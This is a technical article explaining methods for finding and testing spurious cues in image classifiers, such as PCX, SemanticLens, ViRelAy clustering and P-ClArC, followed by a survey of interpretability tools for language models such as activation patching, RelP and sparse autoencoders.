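PCX flags predictions that differ from the training data, so it will not flag a shortcut that is common there. In the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept of VGG-16's prototype was a faint grey watermark in Chinese characters that covers the whole picture, so PCX would not flag a carton for having this watermark. Dreyer and colleagues found a second problem in a group of predictions far from the prototype. These were for photographs of cats sitting in cartons, from which the network had learned to use cat features as evidence for "carton". Analysts therefore have to inspect the prototypes before using them to check new predictions.

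Prototypes also exposed labeling errors, such as tigers labeled "tiger cat" and buses labeled "passenger car", a class meant for railway carriages. The "Windsor tie" class had so many low-resolution images that VGG-16 used blur as evidence for it.

When networks were trained on photographs of birds, PCX detected images from unrelated datasets with an average score of 98.0, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A standard method that uses the network's confidence scored 92.0. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an established method called Energy scored slightly higher than PCX on average, but it does not explain its results.

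### Which relevance values to group

Dreyer and colleagues compared several inputs for the mixture model. In one test, they computed eight prototypes for eight related classes, such as species of cat, and measured how often the model assigned a new image to the right one, where guessing would give 12.5%. In another, they measured how well the model recognised images from other classes of the same family as outliers, where guessing would give 50. The three figures in each cell are for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0.

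| Input | Correct assignment (%) | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 |
| LRP, several rules combined | 42.3, 56.5, 50.2 | 65.6, 73.3, 68.2 |
| Maximum activation | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |

Relevance clearly works better than activation here. More surprisingly, the epsilon rule alone beat the combination of rules that specialists recommend for heatmaps. The combination gave more stable prototypes but worse assignments, which limits the value of that stability. An analyst who has tuned a combination of rules for readable heatmaps should therefore also test the epsilon rule alone before grouping concepts. However, this evaluation used different classes as its "strategies", and strategies within one class may be much harder to separate.

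### How many prototypes?

Users have to choose the number of clouds, and their choice affects the findings. The cats in cartons got their own prototype only after Dreyer and colleagues increased the number. Using more prototypes also improved assignment and outlier detection, but made the prototypes less stable when the researchers recomputed them on different parts of the data. The researchers leave choosing the number automatically to future work.

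A reasonable way to choose the number of prototypes is to fit the mixture on half of a class's images, adding one prototype at a time, and stop when the other half no longer becomes more probable under the mixture. The analyst can also check whether both halves produce similar prototypes. This guards against prototypes that describe a few accidental images, but it won't reveal a "true" number, because a gradual change, such as from close-ups to distant views, has no natural boundaries.

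The covariance matrices are often a more serious limit. With 512 channels, each matrix contains 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 separate values. Determining a full matrix of this size takes at least 513 images, and estimating it reliably takes more. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so five prototypes have only about 260 each. Software usually compensates by adding a small constant to each variance, and the distances then depend heavily on that constant.

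Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with little data. Simpler alternatives are to keep only the variances, reduce the number of channels first, or use k-means, which needs no covariances. In their comparison, k-means assigned 55.7%, 62.8% and 66.9% of images correctly for the three networks, so the full mixture gained at most about four percentage points. K-means is probably the better choice for small classes.

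### SemanticLens

None of these methods names the channels, and a person can't look through example images for thousands of them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) automates this step. SemanticLens collects the images that activate each unit most strongly and crops away the irrelevant parts. Thirty images per unit were enough in the ImageNet experiments. The tool then passes the crops through CLIP or a similar model, which represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. The average of the resulting vectors, ϑ, represents the unit.

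To search for a concept, the analyst enters a word or picture, and the software ranks the units by this score:

score = cos(ϑ, v) − cos(ϑ, v₀)

The cosine, cos, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The vector v represents the search term, and v₀ represents an empty text. Suppose a unit has a cosine of 0.27 with "palm tree", 0.18 with "wheel" and 0.20 with the empty text. Subtracting the empty-text cosine gives scores of 0.07 for "palm tree" and −0.02 for "wheel", so the unit is labelled "palm tree". A unit with no positive score stays unlabelled.

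Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Over a hundred of its units matched "dog". A search for "person" found a unit for dark skin, which the network also used to recognise steel drums. For the class "ox", they listed valid concepts such as curved horns, then used CRP to find which units mattered. Some important units matched none of the labels in the first analysis. Inspecting these by hand showed that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, so unlabelled units deserve at least as much attention as labelled ones.

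The researchers then generated pictures that contained these cues but no ox. When the pictures contained only one cue, the "ox" score separated them almost perfectly from real photographs of oxen. The network ranked "ox" among its top five classes for more than half of the pictures that combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees. This is good evidence, much better than the labels alone could give, that the cues influence the output in combination.

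An audit of 26 more classes found none in which all the relevant units matched valid concepts. To recognize shovels, for example, the network also used snow. This result depends partly on which concepts the researchers decided were valid, and a little relevance on snow need not cause any errors. Even if the network has no unit for Angus or Hereford cattle, it could represent those breeds with a combination of units, none of which would match the name.

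The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 14 August 2025. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute that developed the tool, offers a live demonstration, and the code is available as a package called semanticlens. The short example on the package's PyPI page selects images by activation and uses an older CLIP model from OpenAI, whereas the ResNet study cropped images by relevance and used Mobile-CLIP. A user who copies the example may therefore get different labels from those in the study.

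### Labels that fit only the top examples

SemanticLens can mislabel a unit that responds to both dogs and keyboards, because the average of the two groups may be closest to a label that fits neither. The tool therefore splits each unit's example images into two clusters and calculates a score, which is 1 minus the cosine between the clusters. A cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, which means the unit probably has one meaning. A cosine of 0.2 gives a score of 0.8, a sign that the label may be unreliable. In studies with more than 218 participants, the tool's measures of interpretability correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. By these measures, vision transformers, the architecture behind many recent vision models, had less interpretable units than ResNets.

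But the score and the judgements both concern the images that activate a unit most. Thirty images are about 0.002% of the ImageNet training set. A unit whose top 30 images all show palm trees may respond half as strongly to ferns, umbrellas or any jagged outline, and there may be thousands of such images.

Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens on a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions, and found units for rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on melanoma images without artefacts rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, but tinting other images red still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma cases by over 20%. Only retraining on images with added artefacts made the network much less sensitive to them. One likely explanation is that other units also carried information about redness, even though their top examples and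 labels didn't suggest it.

To check a unit's label, an analyst can draw images from the whole range of activations, say 20 from each tenth of the range, and count how many fit the label. The analyst can also collect images with and without the concept and see whether the unit responds more strongly to those with it. Both checks are worth doing before deleting a unit.

### Newer labelling tools and sparse autoencoders

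Two methods from April 2026 replace a fixed list of labels with text from generative models. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels and refine them over several rounds, without training. It works on convolutional networks and on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives contrastive examples, which show what the unit should be distinguished from, to a model that handles both images and text. These examples help because a unit's top examples can fit several labels. Thirty pictures of zebras fit "zebra", "stripes" and "animal on grass" equally well, but a picture of a striped shirt that leaves the unit inactive rules out "stripes". A fluent label still needs the same checks as one from a list, and perhaps more, because it can sound specific without being accurate.

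Better labels can't help much if a unit has several meanings. Sparse autoencoders, better known from research on language models, replace the units with a new set of features. They learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of features, only a few of which can be active for any one image. The Top-K version keeps the K most active features and sets the rest to zero. If a unit responds to both text and whiskers, training may produce a separate feature for each.

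*Contrastive Semantic Projection* includes such features in its experiments, taken from autoencoders trained on CLIP, alongside ordinary channels from two ResNets. SemanticLens and PCX could in principle also use them, since both need only example images or relevance values for each feature. Dreyer and colleagues studied ordinary units, however, and left autoencoders to future work. Unlike channels, these features lose some information, because the activations rebuilt from them never match the originals exactly. If the missing part contains the faint trace of a watermark, no feature will represent it, and it won't appear in any prototype or search. Before using the features, an analyst should put the rebuilt activations back into the network and count how many predictions change, especially in the small groups where a rare strategy would be.

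## Inspecting clusters and testing what they suggest

Each cluster is a list of sample numbers, so an analyst has to look at the images to interpret it. Anders and colleagues built ViRelAy, a web-based viewer, for this purpose. It links the source images, their attributions, a two-dimensional plot of the embedding, the cluster labels, and a plot of scores for the category (usually the eigenvalues) on one screen. ViRelAy helps an analyst form a suspicion quickly, but the analyst has to run separate experiments on the model to confirm it.

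### Working in ViRelAy

The analyst first picks a category (usually a class), a clustering and an embedding. Each point in the plot stands for one image, and its colour shows its cluster. A list beside the plot gives the number of images in each cluster, so a group of 12 in a class of 500 is easy to spot. The eigenvalues are on the same screen, so the analyst can check whether the number of clusters fits the eigengap.

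Hovering over a point shows its image. Selecting a group of points shows their images at the bottom of the screen, which can appear unchanged, as heatmaps, or in grey with the heatmap on top. The overlay is best for seeing which part of an object a coarse heatmap covers, while fine-grained attributions are easier to read on their own. The display holds only some of the selected images, so the analyst has to examine a large cluster in several smaller selections.

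A project contains one dataset with one set of attributions, but any number of analyses. An analyst can open several projects in tabs, for example to compare LRP with integrated gradients on the same images. A group that appears with both methods is less likely to be an artifact of one method.

The export button saves the current view and the selected points as a file, and the share button puts them into a web address. A colleague with access to the same project can open the same selection. The file is also a convenient starting point for experiments because it identifies the images in the suspicious group.

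According to its documentation, ViRelAy supports only images, and attributions should have the same shape as the input. Analysts who work with time series or text need another viewer, and anyone who kept only pooled heatmaps will have to recompute the full ones. Clusters based on channel relevances should still work, because the analysis file stores embeddings and cluster labels separately from the attributions. The viewer would then show ordinary pixel heatmaps for images the analyst had grouped by concept.

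### The horses with copyright notices

Anders and colleagues demonstrate ViRelAy on a case that Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019. The model, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, is a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that is not a deep network. They ran SpRAy on its attributions and compared the t-SNE plots of different classes.

For birds, the points form one fairly even cloud, which suggests that the attributions are broadly similar. For horses, the points form a large main cloud with several smaller groups outside it. The researchers opened a drop-shaped group at the bottom of the plot and found that all its photographs had a copyright notice along the lower edge. In the overlay view, most of the relevance was on the notice instead of the horse. The other outlying groups had the same cause, each with a slightly different version of the notice. Here, one strategy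 split into several clusters because its cue varied.

The researchers already knew about the notices, so the case shows that the software can display such a cue, but not that a newcomer would find it. They also describe the result only as an indication of Clever Hans behaviour. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) examined the same dataset with heatmaps that account for the network's uncertainty. The relevance was on the notice in one horse photograph and on the rider in another. The rider is harder to judge because a person on horseback is real evidence of a horse, but a classifier that depends on riders may miss horses without them.

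### What a cluster leaves open

The images in a cluster usually share more than one feature. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders and colleagues found a cluster of ImageNet photographs of stoles (long scarves) with rounded image corners. The photographs also all showed the same person wearing the same blue stole, so it was impossible to tell from the cluster alone which of these features the network used.

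A distinct cluster may also be harmless. For the class "swimming trunks", the researchers left out one cluster at a time to see which contributed most to the tau score. The top two clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third of the 32 clusters pointed to a questionable cue, bare male upper bodies. An analyst who looked only at the most distinct cluster would have missed it.

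A cluster therefore suggests a hypothesis about the model. To test it, the analyst has to change the suspected cue, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the predictions change.

### Testing a suspected cue

Suppose an analyst finds a cluster of 40 horse photographs and suspects a copyright notice. All the counts in this example are invented.

The analyst first counts how often the notice occurs. It appears in 38 of the cluster's 40 photographs and 22 of the other 460 horse photographs, or 12% of the class, but in only 4 of 2,000 photographs from other classes. Of the 64 photographs with a notice, 60 show horses, so a classifier could predict "horse" from the notice alone and be right for 94% of them. If the notice were equally common in every class, learning to detect it would have done little to improve the classifier's accuracy.

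Counting by hand takes a long time in large datasets. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up with a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction h in a layer's activations that represents the cue. The CAV is estimated from a few images with the cue and some without, and all other images are then ranked by the score hᵀa(x), where a(x) is the list of activations for image x. If h = (0.6, 0.8), an image with activations (1, 2) scores 2.2 and one with (2, 0) scores 1.2. A person checks the top-ranked images, corrects their labels, and estimates the direction again. Checking some low-ranked images also helps, since the first few examples may not cover every form of the cue.

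The classifier recognises 57 of the 60 horse photographs that have the notice. Next, the analyst covers the notice with grass or sand copied from nearby, and 30 of the 57 predictions change. As a control, the analyst edits an area of equal size elsewhere along the lower edge in the same way, and 3 predictions change.

Removing a cue can understate how much the model relies on it. As Anders and colleagues point out, spurious cues almost always appear alongside valid evidence, so the horse alone may be enough for a correct prediction once the notice is gone. Recording the class scores as well as the predictions helps detect this. Opaque notices are also hard to remove cleanly, because the pixels behind them are lost.

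Adding the cue to other images is usually easier. The analyst takes 200 photographs of other animals that have no notice and that the classifier does not label "horse". The classifier labels 70 of them "horse" when the analyst pastes in the notice, and 10 when the analyst pastes in the same letters scrambled.

| Edit (invented counts) | Photographs | Changed predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
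| Remove the notice from horse photographs | 57 | 30 | 53% |
| Control: cover an equal area elsewhere | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Add the notice to photographs of other animals | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Control: add scrambled letters | 200 | 10 | 5% |

After subtracting the control, the effect of the notice is 47 percentage points for removal and 30 for insertion. If 62 of the 200 photographs changed only with the notice, 2 only with the scrambled letters and 8 with both, the 95% confidence interval for the insertion effect is about 23 to 37 points.

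The choice of control affects what the test can show. Using scrambled letters tests whether this particular notice affects the classifier more than other text does. If the scrambled letters had changed the label of 65 photographs to "horse", the classifier would probably be responding to text in general, and a blank strip would be a better control.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses the share of images that switch to the cue's class as a "spurious score". In its experiments, a network with a score above 0.85 counts as relying on the cue, and one with scores below 0.1 counts as normal. The classifier in the example scores 0.35, which is between these thresholds, so it uses the notice but often follows other evidence.

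Finally, the analyst repeats the test on photographs that were not used to find the cluster or design the edit. Suppose the notice now changes the classification to "horse" for 64 of 200 new photographs, and the scrambled letters change it for 12. The effect is 26 percentage points instead of 30. The effect is often somewhat smaller on new data because analysts tend to choose the position and size of the edit that worked best the first time.

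### Suspicious cues in ImageNet

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applied SpRAy to a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The researchers first checked whether the tau score identifies classes with suspicious cues. They looked for cues in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, relying on what they call their "subjective human understanding" of the images. Among the top 20, classes with a cue tended to have higher scores than classes without one. In the other two groups, the ranking was close to chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained a cue. This supports inspecting the highest-scoring classes first, but not relying on the order of the rest.

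They then tested several of the cues by inserting them into images. For each cue, they fine-tuned two copies of the network on 100 ImageNet classes for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They trained one copy on the unmodified images and the other on images from all classes with the cue added at random, so that the cue no longer indicated any particular class. They call the second method augmentative class artifact compensation, or A-ClArC. They tested both copies on the original validation images, then on the same images with the cue added to each.

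| Class | Cue | Accuracy with the cue in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Cutting pattern | Collapsed for the ordinary copy; about 50% after A-ClArC |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre | Clearly better after A-ClArC |
| Stole | Mannequin head | Slightly better after A-ClArC |
| Garbage truck | Watermark in the lower left corner | Little effect on either copy |
| Carton | Small Alibaba watermark | Little effect, no visible improvement |
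| Stole | Rounded image corners | Little effect on either copy |

The garbage trucks are the best example of how a convincing cluster and heatmaps do not guarantee a large effect. Their cluster was clearly separate and the heatmaps put high relevance on the watermark, but adding the watermark to every image hardly changed the accuracy. The watermark may still raise the score for "garbage truck" without making it the highest of the 100 scores.

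The jigsaw result has the opposite problem. The pattern alters much of the picture, so some of the lost accuracy may come from damage to the image. It is also debatable whether the cue is spurious, since a cutting pattern is what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. The cue seemed suspicious because the same digital pattern recurred in many images.

Successfully removing a cue can lower a network's accuracy on an ordinary test set. If the test images of horses have the same notices as the training images, a network that stops using the notices will probably become less accurate on those images. The researchers therefore compared the two copies on images where the cue was no longer informative.

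### Suppressing a cue without retraining

The same researchers propose a faster correction, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which edits a layer's activations while the network runs. It uses a direction v of length 1 that represents the cue, and replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz),

where z is the average activation for images without the cue. The first two terms remove the part of the activations that lies along v, and the last term puts back a typical amount. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (8, 9), the part along v is 12. If the typical amount is 2, the correction subtracts 10v and leaves (2, 1).

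They tested this on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs. Colourful plasters appear in only one of its classes, "melanocytic nevus", a benign mole. A network that treats a plaster as a sign of a benign mole could miss a melanoma next to a plaster. When they added the plaster direction to the activations of one layer, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the average for "melanocytic nevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. With P-ClArC, the averages returned to about 0.96 and 0.52.

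The recovery is less impressive than it looks because P-ClArC sets the part along v to a fixed amount, which cancels any added multiple of v by construction. In the small example, adding 5v to the activations gives (11, 13), and the correction again leaves (2, 1). The researchers acknowledge that this test is not enough on its own. The rise from 0.51 to 0.94 is more informative because it shows that the direction pushes predictions towards the benign class. They also found that P-ClArC reduced the relevance of real plasters in example images. Pasting plasters into melanoma photographs would be a more direct test.

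A random direction is a good control for this kind of edit. On handwritten digits with coloured cues, correcting along the estimated direction improved accuracy when the colour appeared in all classes, while correcting along random directions made it much worse. The improvement therefore depended on the direction, not just on editing the activations.

Results were worse on photographs of faces, where a network had learned to use shirt collars as evidence for "male". The estimated direction also responded to uncovered ears, which often appeared with collars in the examples. Suppressing the direction lowered the network's overall accuracy, and in some photographs of women the collar became more relevant. The researchers had estimated the direction from photographs of men, because the dataset contains few women with collars, so the correction was least reliable for the women it was meant to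 help.

### Medical data and models trained without labels

Pahde and colleagues extended this work to four medical tasks: detecting melanoma, digestive tract abnormalities, enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and heart disease in electrocardiograms. They report finding planted and naturally occurring cues that VGG-16, ResNet-50 and vision transformers relied on, and reducing that reliance.

Their work shows that the type of cue limits which tests are possible. Rulers, plasters and pacemakers have a definite location, so the software can compute a heatmap of the CAV score and turn it into a mask, which saves an expert from outlining each object by hand. A slight colour shift from a particular scanner has no outline, so the analyst has to change the colours of the whole image. Some cues overlap with medically important areas, and cutting them out would destroy valid evidence. Others are hard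 to separate even inside the network, for example when the same representation covers both lesion colour and natural variation in skin tone.

A cue can also enter before anyone trains a classifier. Many classifiers build on a foundation model, which has learned to represent images from a large collection without task-specific labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a more varied collection on GitHub. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH X-ray correctly but gave a false alarm for 40% of the COVID-negative cases from the GitHub collection.

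To find the reason, they explained the similarity between two images instead of a class score. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. In two example pairs of COVID-19 cases, much of the similarity came from text on both X-rays. This is a plausible explanation for the false alarms, but it rests on only two pairs. The 535 images from GitHub alone form 142,845 pairs, so a full analysis would again need grouping.

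The tests on general-purpose models are stronger evidence. With CLIP, part of the similarity between two garbage trucks came from a logo in the lower left corner. Adding a logo to every test image reduced the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier for eight kinds of truck from 85.0% to 80.5%. A conventionally trained network was generally more stable in these tests, which suggests that the edits themselves did little damage. A similar watermark had hardly affected VGG-16 in the ImageNet study. A cue that affects one model may therefore not affect another, although the two studies used different sets of classes.

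In pictures of fish, the models responded mainly to the people. To test this, the researchers kept only images that contained people and rebalanced the classes. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Selecting existing images avoids unnatural edits, but the selected images may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

Kauffmann and colleagues also found a cue that people would hardly see. They studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each new photograph with photographs of good products. Its attributions, averaged over all the defective items, showed that it relied partly on very fine image detail unrelated to the defects. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths out such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality had improved. Averaging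 worked because the researchers had sorted the attributions by level of detail instead of position, and the cue was at the same level in every image.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The developers of LRP and SpRAy did most of this work, and the main objection comes from outside their group. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help someone who does not already know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They compared networks that relied on the added cue with normal networks.

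The table gives their results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. The numbers measure visual similarity, where 1 means identical. The researchers counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes back only positive signals.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
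|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of an affected network and the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Heatmaps of affected and normal networks, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Heatmap of a normal network and the tag's location, images with the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the methods can reveal a visible cue when it is in the image. The second row represents an analyst who sees only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this analyst. By their own scale, the similarity is weak for three of the four methods, so the heatmaps did differ. But an analyst normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with, and a difference on images without the cue would not point to the cue.

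The third row is the most worrying for anyone who clusters attributions, because heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the network did not use it. Clusters of such heatmaps could suggest a strategy that doesn't exist. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

They also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were told about possible spurious cues. Among those who weren't, the median rating for a network affected by such cues was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation tested. The explanations made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only for participants who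 knew about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures a network's sensitivity to a user-specified concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the general conclusion, stating in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a measure for fairly comparing different types of explanation at this task. A better measure can identify the methods worth using, but the results on false alarms and blurred backgrounds remain a concern for the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested.

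### How far grouping answers the objection

Dataset-wide analysis answers part of the objection. An analyst who computes attributions for the whole training set will include the tagged images even without knowing about the tag, so the situation in the table's second row does not arise. If the tagged images form a cluster, the analyst also sees the tag many times in a row instead of once. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding around the aeroplanes this way after missing it in individual heatmaps.

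But there is little evidence on how often this works. Adebayo and colleagues tested individual explanations, not clusters. The ImageNet study lists cues its researchers found, but nobody knows how many they missed. Delzer and Bender, who knew the cues in their own data, doubted that someone else could find them.

An experiment in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* shows that clustering can miss even a simple cue. The researchers trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each with 20% of one digit's examples in a distinctive colour. They then gave every test digit that colour. Five networks with clearly separate clusters fell below 30% accuracy, as expected. But the network trained with coloured eights had hardly separable clusters, even though it often mistook other coloured digits for eights.

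In another test, the researchers looked for outliers in the activations instead of the attributions. They added a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels to a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, and an established outlier method identified the marked images barely better than chance. The same method worked perfectly when the patch marked images of other classes that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as aeroplanes. Ordinary spurious cues are harder to detect because the marked images still look like typical members of their class.

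Grouping also cannot reveal a cue that the attributions never highlight, such as the blurred background. As with PCX, a cue that appears in almost every image of a class may produce no outliers, so the analyst needs to inspect the largest cluster too. If the cue is missing from the data the analyst examines, neither clusters nor heatmaps will show it.

False alarms are easier to deal with than missed cues. Removing or adding a tag that the network ignores should have no more effect than the control edits, but these tests cannot reveal a cue that nobody has noticed.

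An analyst can estimate their detection rate with a blind trial. A colleague plants different cues in copies of the training data, trains a network on each, and uses insertion tests to confirm that the networks learned them. The analyst then inspects these networks, mixed with normal ones, without knowing which are which. Finding the cue in six out of ten affected networks would suggest a detection rate of 60%, although with so few networks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The trial should include diffuse cues such as blur as well as watermarks, because success in finding watermarks is only weak evidence that the analyst can find diffuse cues.

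## Software for studying language models across many prompts

Most of the tools described so far are for image classifiers, which score every input against the same list of classes. A language model such as GPT-2 instead reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a score, called a logit, for how well it continues the text. To write a whole answer, a program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

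An analyst studying a language model has no class to explain and must choose a target. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". A common target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model gives "Mary" the higher probability. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and often test new methods on it.

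The same prompt can also produce different answers, because programs often pick tokens partly at random. An analyst can fix one continuation and study its score, or sample several and treat each as a separate case. Most of the studies below use tasks with one-token answers, which avoids the problem but leaves long answers largely unexplored.

Prompts also differ in length, and their tokens can't always be matched by position the way pixels can in photographs of the same size. The seventh token may be a name in one prompt and a comma in another. Software can instead match tokens by role, such as "the second name", or add up a component's values over all tokens, like the channel totals that help with moving watermarks.

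Finally, analysts usually care less about which words mattered (in the example, obviously the names) than about how the model gets from the words to the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the parts involved. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through the model from input to output. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and MLP blocks process the information within each list. Both add their results to the stream instead of overwriting it. A circuit is a set of these components and the connections between them that produces a particular behaviour.

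### Activation patching

Activation patching measures the effect of one component by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. The two runs use different prompts. The "clean" prompt could be the one about Mary and John, and the "corrupt" prompt could be a version in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John".

Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3 for the clean prompt and −3 for the corrupt one. The analyst runs the clean prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with its value from the corrupt run. If the difference falls from 3 to 1, the head has an effect of +2, a third of the gap between the two prompts. If the difference rises to 5, the effect is −2, which means the head's clean output was lowering the logit of the right answer, "Mary", relative to "John".

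With some corrupt prompts, patching can miss components that the model's answer depends on. For example, some components may only detect that a name should come next. Their activations are about the same in both runs, so patching them changes little.

Patching can also go in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupt one, to test whether a component is enough to restore the right answer. The two directions can give different results. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, although each could do the job alone.

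Every component needs its own run on each prompt, so the computing time adds up. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) covers models with up to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks. Patching each of these on 1,000 prompts takes about 1.2 million runs, or 16.5 hours at 20 runs per second. At the same rate, patching individual neurons, of which these models have up to 350,208, would take more than 200 days.

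Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupt activations by the gradient of the score. If the activation differs by 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1.5. A popular version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient along a path between the clean and corrupt runs, as integrated gradients does.

### LRP for language models

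LRP has to be adapted for language models because they often multiply activations by each other. AttnLRP and relevance patching (RelP) are two adapted versions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use RelP in *ADAG*, a program that finds and describes circuits.

If a model multiplies 2 by 3, multiplying each input by its gradient gives each an attribution of 6, for a total of 12, although the product is only 6. RelP halves the gradients, so each input gets 3. It treats most other nonlinear steps as multiplication by a constant. It also passes nothing back through the part of an attention head that determines which tokens the head reads from, so its attributions can show what information a head copied but not why it read from a particular token.

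The choice between RelP and EAP-IG greatly affects the results. Li and Subramani used both to find circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same tasks. On average, the two methods' circuits for one task overlapped by only 23%. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task. It is safer to use one method throughout a study and confirm the most important components by actually patching them.

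### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders, introduced above for image models, can also replace the neurons in a layer of a language model with features that are easier to interpret. One feature might be active on the names of places in Texas and another on legal language.

Each feature has a direction in the layer's activations. Analysts can test a feature's effect on the output by adding a multiple of that direction while the model runs, which strengthens the feature, or subtracting it, which weakens the feature. A transcoder is a related network that learns to reproduce an MLP block's computation using similar features. Analysts can use transcoders to trace how one feature influences the next through the MLP blocks.

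People or language models name these features from the texts that activate them most, which has the same weakness as naming image units from their top examples. Short excerpts can also leave out words that a neuron's activation depends on. Arora and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers often depended on words further back.

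### Which library for which task

*MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) outlines what the main libraries do and presents a framework that connects several of them. TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene give access to a model's internal values. SAELens provides sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia is a website for exploring their features.

Two newer packages are more specialised. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which finds and evaluates circuits. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a package for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

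| Task | Tool | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and changing activations | TransformerLens | Standard names and access points for over 200 architectures | Each architecture needs its own support code |
| Recording and changing activations | nnsight | Direct access to PyTorch models, including remote ones | No standard tasks or set of evaluations |
| Recording and changing activations | pyvene | Interventions on supported PyTorch models | Narrower focus on interventions |
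| Learned features | SAELens | Code for loading and training sparse autoencoders | Autoencoders lose some information |
| Learned features | Neuronpedia | Features and example texts in a browser | Covers only models and features on the site |
| LRP | RelP, in CircuitKIT and *ADAG* | Attributions for internal components | Limited testing in CircuitKIT |
| Finding and evaluating circuits | CircuitKIT 1.0.0 | 13 search methods and six kinds of check | One set of scores per task |
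| Reward models | reward-lens 1.0.0 | Attribution, patching and feature analysis | Very small built-in test sets |

TransformerLens is a good default for models it supports. nnsight is better for models that TransformerLens doesn't support or that are too large for the analyst's own hardware.

CircuitKIT 1.0.0, the first stable release, dates from July 2026 and requires Python 3.10 or later. Its developers tested it with TransformerLens 2.18 and plan to support version 3, so installing the newest TransformerLens alongside it may cause errors. CircuitKIT's code is public, but its licence is "source-available" rather than open source, so companies may want to read the terms before using it. The reward-lens paper, from April 2026, describes version 1.0.0 of reward-lens.

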